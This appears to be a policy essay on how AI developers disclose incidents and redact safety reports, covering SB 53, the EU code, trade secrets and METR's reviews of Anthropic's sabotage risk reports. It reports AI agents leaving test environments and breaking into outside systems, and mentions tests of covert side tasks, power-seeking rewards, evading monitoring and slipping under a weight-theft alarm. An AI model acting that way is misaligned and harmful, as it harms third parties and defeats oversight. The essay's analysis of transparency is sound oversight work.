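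A developer can reasonably be cautious about drawing conclusions before an investigation is finished. On 30 July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than one of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. A month later, it also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness. Casar similarly complained that OpenAI's first disclosures had made the Hugging Face attack look far smaller than it was. But Anthropic did not have to revise its basic statement that the test machines had internet access. A developer can publish established facts about its tooling early, label them as preliminary, and wait before explaining why a model behaved as it did.

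Third parties may also have a right to confidentiality. A victim may not want its name in a report, and a testing company may have promised not to identify its customers. The report can still describe the fault and give the number of customers affected.

### Warn, repair, then explain

These cases suggest a sequence similar to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but with two groups to warn, the victims and other users of the faulty tooling:

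1. **Private warning.** Within days of identifying a victim or another user of the same setup, the developer tells them what to check, even if it does not yet know the full cause.
2. **Repair.** The developer, supplier or victim fixes the fault, and they agree on a date for publication.
3. **Technical account.** On that date, the developer explains what failed, how long the fault lasted, how many organisations it affected and how others can check for it. It leaves out victims' names and any weakness that is still open.

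The first two steps went fairly well in the Irregular incidents. Anthropic told Irregular three days after identifying the break-ins, and Irregular told OpenAI two days after that. The third step went badly. Readers had to piece together the fault from several companies' statements, and the reported number of developers involved was wrong until September. A joint account in August could have given the right number without naming Google.

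OpenAI failed at the first step with Medicare. Under this sequence, it would have written to Services Australia in mid-August, preferably through both the national cyber security agency and the public inbox. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident may have compromised three other government systems, whose operators would have needed the same warning. An agreed announcement date would also have helped government staff in Canberra, who worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

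The Hugging Face incident shows a weakness in the sequence. OpenAI could not warn the victim because it had not noticed the attack, and its short public notice later helped Anthropic, which a private warning might not have reached. The developer should therefore also publish a brief notice as soon as it has contained the incident, unless even that would reveal an unfixed flaw. In the notice, the developer can report that models left a test environment and reached outside systems, and urge other developers to check their own records.

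After agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, the UK AI Security Institute reported the incident within about a week and described the repairs later. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity on 28 July and told the company on 3 August. The institute published an incident report the next day and paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October after the first phase of repairs was complete, gave other testers details of the new controls that had allowed the institute to resume most testing.

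## Rules and tests for a claimed security reason

Irregular and Google did not claim that security required them to leave details out. A developer that does make this claim asks readers to accept its judgement about text they cannot see. A law can require the developer to explain the omission, and an outside reviewer can read the withheld text. Readers without access can still often work out whether a report's conclusions depend on what is missing.

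### California's redaction rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of that size.

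A developer may redact these documents where this is necessary for:

- protecting its trade secrets
- protecting its cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting the national security of the United States
- complying with federal or state law

The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

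The list separates cybersecurity from public safety and trade secrets, so a developer that follows it carefully has to say which one it means. If the developer removed details to keep intruders out, a footnote that mentions only "public safety considerations" would describe the reason poorly.

A developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception is reasonable in principle, since even a heading such as "Servers without monitoring" could help an attacker. But the developer is the first to judge how much it can safely say, and could use the exception to say almost nothing.

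The rule also does little to stop developers from leaving out details without saying so. The transparency report must cover such things as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. It does not have to cover chips, clusters or serving software, so a developer that never writes a section on hardware has made no redaction that it would need to explain.

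The rule applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with that part of the law, so it may not cover some of the most informative ones. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that the report might serve some regulatory requirements but was not designed to meet them fully, and that it handled California's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. It is therefore unclear whether the law required Anthropic to give any explanation for the redacted appendix in that report.

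The five-year retention period outlasts many security reasons. A software version that was sensitive in 2026 will almost certainly be harmless to reveal by 2031, and an investigator could then compare the original text with the developer's explanation. But the redaction rule does not require the developer to publish a detail once the reason for hiding it no longer applies.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not see. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The act, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these reports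 from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the incidents anonymised and combined.

That arrangement is a form of tiered access, but it does not extend to redacted passages, because the redaction rule does not require developers to send the hidden text to anyone. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Its clause on theft covers stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that exposed very poor security might never be reported to the office unless it met another part of the definition.

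Two other parts of the law could deter false explanations. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. It also protects certain employees who report violations. Outside readers could not find out that a "cybersecurity" redaction really hid an embarrassing test result, but an employee who knew could tell the attorney general.

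### Who may see the unredacted text

Other lawmakers have considered giving officials the full text. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, compared draft bills from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois two weeks before California's became law. All four let developers redact their safety documents but required them to describe and justify the redactions. Under every bill except California's, the attorney general could ask to see the unredacted version. New York's bill, the RAISE Act, also gave this power to the state's homeland security division.

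New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The earlier draft is therefore not a reliable guide to what New York's officials can now demand.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI distinguishes more clearly between what companies give the regulator and what they publish. Companies can sign the voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories give the EU's AI Office their model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some. They publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries may omit anything that would weaken the companies' safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

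The European approach makes it harder to mislead the regulator but may tell the public less. A Californian reader can see where a passage has been removed because the removal is marked. A European summary doesn't show where facts were left out, and its readers cannot tell whether a missing fact was dangerous, commercially valuable or too detailed to include.

### Trade secrets and the case for deference

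Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, was mainly worried about trade secrets. Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. In AI this could include a model's architecture, its training compute, a research idea or the knowledge that a method does not work.

Hattingh identified two ways such a broad exemption could defeat the purpose of a transparency law. First, a genuine trade secret might also be essential for understanding a risk. For example, a developer might invent an efficient safety test that competitors could copy once they knew its basic idea, and then redact the whole test. Second, a company might call something a trade secret on weak grounds because it has other reasons to hide it. Courts usually settle such claims only when somebody sues, and the draft bills gave nobody a clear way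 to contest one.

He proposed two changes. The first was a public-interest limit, so that a developer could not use trade secrecy to hide information that people need in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The second was a procedure for checking redactions:

1. The developer sends its proposed redactions and reasons to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general compares them with the legal standard.
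3. If the attorney general objects, the company can defend the redaction or suggest another way to disclose the information.
4. The company publishes the corrected document.

California's enacted redaction rule includes neither change, so this part of his criticism still applies there.

Critics sometimes underrate the case for deferring to developers. Publishing a trade secret destroys its value, and a successful appeal cannot restore it. Developers also understand their own systems better than state officials do. Each unredacted copy is another that thieves could steal, and a government office holding the secrets of several AI companies would be a very attractive target.

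Forced disclosure can also be unconstitutional. American law treats trade secrets as property, which the government may not take without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data about pesticides. The Court held that publishing data the agency had earlier promised Monsanto to keep secret would be a taking, but publishing data Monsanto submitted after the law changed, without such a promise, would not.

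Hattingh drew the opposite lesson from these cases. The outcome depends on whether a company reasonably expected secrecy when it invested, and generous exemptions help to create that expectation. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products, partly because the companies had long been allowed to keep them secret. A state that does not limit AI companies' trade-secret claims now may find it harder to do so later.

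His proposal also leaves most of the deference in place. Developers would still decide first what to redact, and the state could choose how much evidence to demand and whether to review every claim or only some. Even a small sample can catch unjustified redactions. If a document had 20 redactions and three were unjustified, an official who checked five at random would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the three.

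Both changes limit only trade secrecy claims, which would give companies a reason to relabel commercial secrets as security matters, much as Microsoft raised new security concerns after its antitrust settlement. An official checking redactions should therefore also be able to challenge those made on cybersecurity grounds, with advice from someone who knows how attackers work.

### METR's four criteria

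METR has tested Anthropic's redactions in much the way that an official might. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff compared the full text with the public version and asked about:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether the reviewers agreed with the reasons given in public
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency
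- **Materiality:** whether any redaction mattered to the reviewers' substantive disagreements with the report

The public can see only part of the evidence for the first two criteria. A marked gap shows where something is missing, but not whether the stated reason fits the contents. Materiality is usually the most important criterion for someone deciding whether to believe a report, because a redaction may hide the main evidence or nothing that affects the conclusion, however well it is justified.

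METR used the same criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. The sabotage report is separate from the company-wide risk report Anthropic published the same month.

| | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fairly small cuts about data filtering, training, differences between models, and internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote |
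| Justification | METR agreed that the cuts fitted the stated misuse and commercial reasons | METR broadly agreed but wanted one label changed |
| Balance | Reasonable | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Two kinds of detail mattered | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The two material details in the pilot report were the estimated increase in effective compute and the difference between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Both concerned how much more capable Anthropic's newer models were. Effective compute measures how much computation a model's performance would have required with a fixed set of algorithms. If a developer used three times as much computation and its algorithms became twice as efficient, effective compute would rise sixfold.

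Both redactions affected how far readers could trust the report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to pose much danger, and a huge increase in effective compute would have made this argument less plausible. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusion also covered Opus 4.1. It thought Anthropic was right to redact the details but recommended summarising them. The final version included a statement that METR had received the estimate and some information about the differences.

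This was a good compromise. Readers did not know the number, but they knew what kind of number it was, which conclusion it supported and who had seen it. They could also roughly check whether the conclusion would hold at both the smallest and the largest plausible values. If a report's argument holds whether effective compute rose twofold or thirtyfold, readers do not need the exact number to assess it. If it holds only for the smaller increase, they have to rely on the reviewer.

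In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, as the report also said. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons". METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be a better label. Operational security means withholding facts about how an organisation works that would help someone attack it.

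That correction revealed a security reason missing from the public explanation. The general notice at the start of Anthropic's report mentioned only misuse and commercial sensitivity, so a reader who relied on it would have concluded that none of the redactions were meant to protect the company from attack.

The notice changed little afterwards. In its April 2026 update on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic again gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as grounds, but it dropped the word "directly", so the notice now covered text that would "increase misuse-related risk" even indirectly. Adding operational security as a third ground would have helped readers more than widening the misuse ground.

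In its two reviews, METR found little sign that security against intruders was a common reason for redaction. It accepted misuse and commercial reasons for the pilot report, and wanted operational security added to only one label in the Opus 4.6 report. Both reports came from one company and dealt with how its models behave, so other developers' reports could be quite different. Still, readers should not assume that an unexplained gap in a report of this kind is there to protect against intruders.

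### Facts that never reached the draft

A redaction review compares a full document with a shortened one, so it can miss anything the company left out of both. METR received a good deal of such information about Opus 4.6 when Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR stated that it had not reviewed whether each fact from this correspondence belonged in the report.

Some of these facts would have interested readers. Anthropic had used a set of simulations called SHADE-Arena to test whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had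 undetected faults.

Anthropic also told METR that an automated check of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. The check looked for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Staff had briefly examined the unchecked 4% and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which reassured METR considerably.

Neither fact would have helped an intruder, and METR published both. A reviewer can therefore improve a published account by asking about the tests as well as the redactions. For the pilot report, METR used an "assurance checklist" that asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions its argument depended on. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

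Anthropic checked its August 2026 risk report for omissions in a different way. It gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, staff messages and the company's code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that the model had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model assessing a report about Claude models.

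The model objected that Anthropic had completely removed an incident when it could have published an abstracted version. It considered the incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence". thezvi connected the removed incident with a subsection on how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, and worried that the incident might be worse than the failures Anthropic described.

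That location makes a security reason plausible, because a full account of the incident might reveal how to avoid the monitoring. That reason does not explain why Anthropic removed everything. Without describing the gap, the company could probably have stated what kind of rule the model broke, whether anyone was harmed, how long the behaviour lasted and whether the monitoring caught it. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair, which makes leaving out even a short description of the incident harder to defend.

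A model with this much access can search far more material than METR's staff could read, and it found a problem that no outside reader could have found. But Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish its answer. The model's criticism is good evidence that something important is missing, but its approval of the redactions would have been much weaker evidence that they were justified.

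### Auditors who depend on the company

Reviewers with private access can be quite critical. In the automated research section of its company-wide February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The accompanying announcement said that Anthropic was expected to revise the public report, and METR (2026) promised a further review if the changes materially affected its opinions.

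METR accepted a company's confidential evidence and still disagreed with the company in public. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR could publish every disagreement, because they would not hear about any that a company suppressed. The review also covers only one section of the report, so it gives readers no assurance about the redacted appendix.

The terms of a reviewer's access therefore matter. Those for METR's Frontier Risk Report included company approval and silent exit. Approval can let a company hold back a passage it dislikes, and silent exit lets it leave without readers learning that it took part. Such terms may persuade cautious companies to join, and a limited review is usually better than none, but these terms also make the published results look better than the truth.

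Suppose ten companies join a review and four of them have unjustified redactions. If two of those four leave silently, readers will see unjustified redactions at two of eight companies, or 25%, when the true figure was 40%. If the reviewer could name the companies that left, readers would at least know that the results were incomplete.

Requiring an auditor by law would not remove the dependence. The draft bills in Illinois and Michigan would have required an audit by a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade-secret claims, especially as redactions would be a small part of their work. An auditor who wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient.

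Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, offers a possible way around this because it can demand an outside review of the risk reports. Both thezvi and The Next Web pointed out that it had not done so for the August report. A review requested by the trust would be more independent than one arranged by the managers who wrote the report, although the company would presumably still control access to its systems.

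Several changes would make private review more convincing without revealing anything useful to attackers:

- A regulator or trust chooses the reviewer, and the company cannot dismiss the reviewer before the work is finished.
- The contract lets the company remove specific secrets from the review, but not the reviewer's conclusions.
- The reviewer publishes a list of what it asked for and did not receive.
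- If either side ends the review early, the reviewer may announce this.

The reviewer also needs to test the security control itself, since a document about it may be wrong. According to thezvi's account of the August report, a METR staff member looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Reading the public text would not have been enough to find them.

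Sharing secrets with reviewers adds a risk of a leak, but it can be small. At the 0.5% yearly risk per person assumed earlier, five reviewers add about a 2.5% chance of a leak each year. For an alarm setting, the developer can reduce this risk by showing reviewers the setting on its own premises and changing it after the review. The developer cannot replace an unreleased training method, so a 2.5% risk may be too high, and the developer may have to settle for one or two reviewers.

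Different secrets also need different reviewers. A security specialist can judge whether an alarm setting is reasonable but may not know whether a compute estimate is commercially valuable. A regulator can demand records and punish a false statement but may be slow. Academic researchers are best placed to repeat a test, and they often need the software more than the company's secrets. Giving each group only what its task requires is safer than sending everyone the same unredacted report.

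### A worked example

Suppose a developer has drafted this paragraph for a report on a new model. The company, site, software and figures are all invented.

> We trained the model for 60 days on 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Hall 3 of our Marlow Creek site, using 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations. We ran our tests on Swiftserve 4.2.1, with packages from our internal registry at packages.marlow.example. An alarm alerts staff if more than 40 gigabytes leave the cluster in a day. We therefore consider theft of the model's weights unlikely.

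The developer owns the cluster and does not share it with other customers. The site is already on public planning documents, and the same release of Swiftserve runs on the company's public service. A reasonable set of decisions would be:

| Detail | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Publish | It helps people repeat the tests, and attackers cannot run programs on these chips |
| Chip count | Publish | It gives an intruder almost nothing |
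| Site | Blur | The site is public, but the hall would help a saboteur |
| Serving engine | Publish the name | The name alone is of little use, and readers need it |
| Engine version | Delay | Readers need it, but it is sensitive while the release is in use |
| Internal registry | Withhold | It could help an intruder, and readers do not need it |
| Alarm setting | Share privately | An attacker could stay below it, but the conclusion depends on it |
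| Total compute | Publish, with the counting method | It shows which laws may apply |

The developer cannot make all these decisions separately. If it wanted to hide the chip count for commercial reasons, deleting the number would not be enough. A reader who assumed that each chip performed 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could divide the total compute by the length of the run:

8.3 × 10²⁵ / (60 × 86,400 × 8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 20,000 chips

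The developer would also have to state the compute or the duration less precisely. Security does not justify this extra withholding, so the developer should give a commercial reason for it.

The compute figure in the draft needs to be corrected before publication. California's law counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. If this later work used another 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above the law's threshold, while the draft's figure is below it.

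While a developer withholds the engine version for security, outsiders cannot repeat the tests exactly. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing the rest of its test setup immediately. It should also set a deadline for releasing the version, because otherwise a temporary delay could easily become permanent when nobody remembers to end it.

The alarm is the hardest case because the paragraph draws a conclusion from it. A thief who stayed just below the limit would need at least 25 days to copy 1,000 gigabytes of weights, but only two and a half days if the limit were 400 gigabytes a day. The conclusion therefore depends on the limit, and simply removing the limit from the text would leave readers with a reassuring conclusion and no evidence for it. An outside reviewer should check the limit, try to get past the alarm and find out whether staff would notice a slow theft in other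 ways.

After these changes, and assuming that the reviewer supports the conclusion, the paragraph could read:

> We trained the model on 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips at our Marlow Creek site. The first training run lasted 60 days and used 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and later training brought the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. We ran our tests on Swiftserve, with some internal packages. An alarm limits how much data can leave the cluster unnoticed. An outside reviewer tested it and agreed that theft of the weights by criminal groups is unlikely. The review did not cover attacks by states.

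The developer would add this redaction note:

> We withheld four details from this paragraph: the building, the Swiftserve version, the registry address and the alarm setting. We removed the building to protect the site from physical attack, and the registry address for cybersecurity reasons. No conclusion depends on either. Readers need the Swiftserve version to repeat our tests exactly, but for cybersecurity reasons we will not publish it until we have updated our servers, which will be no later than 1 March 2027. We also removed the alarm setting for cybersecurity reasons. Our conclusion about theft depends on that setting. The reviewer saw it, and we have published the reviewer's opinion in full. We removed nothing for commercial reasons, and we will keep the original text for five years.

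The note is about as long as the paragraph, but most reports would need only a few such notes. It reveals that an alarm and an internal registry exist, which almost any intruder would already assume. It gives readers a date to check, a reviewer's opinion to read and a clear statement of which missing detail matters.

The permitted grounds under California's law include cybersecurity but not the physical security of a company's premises. To justify the entry for the building, the developer would have to argue that an attack on the site would endanger public safety or national security. That may well be true of a large data centre, but the developer should make the argument instead of calling physical security "cybersecurity".

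If no outside reviewer has seen the alarm setting, the developer can still keep it secret, but it should make a weaker claim. It could report that it has an alarm and that nobody outside the company has tested it. It should not ask readers to accept that theft is unlikely based on a number they are not allowed to see.
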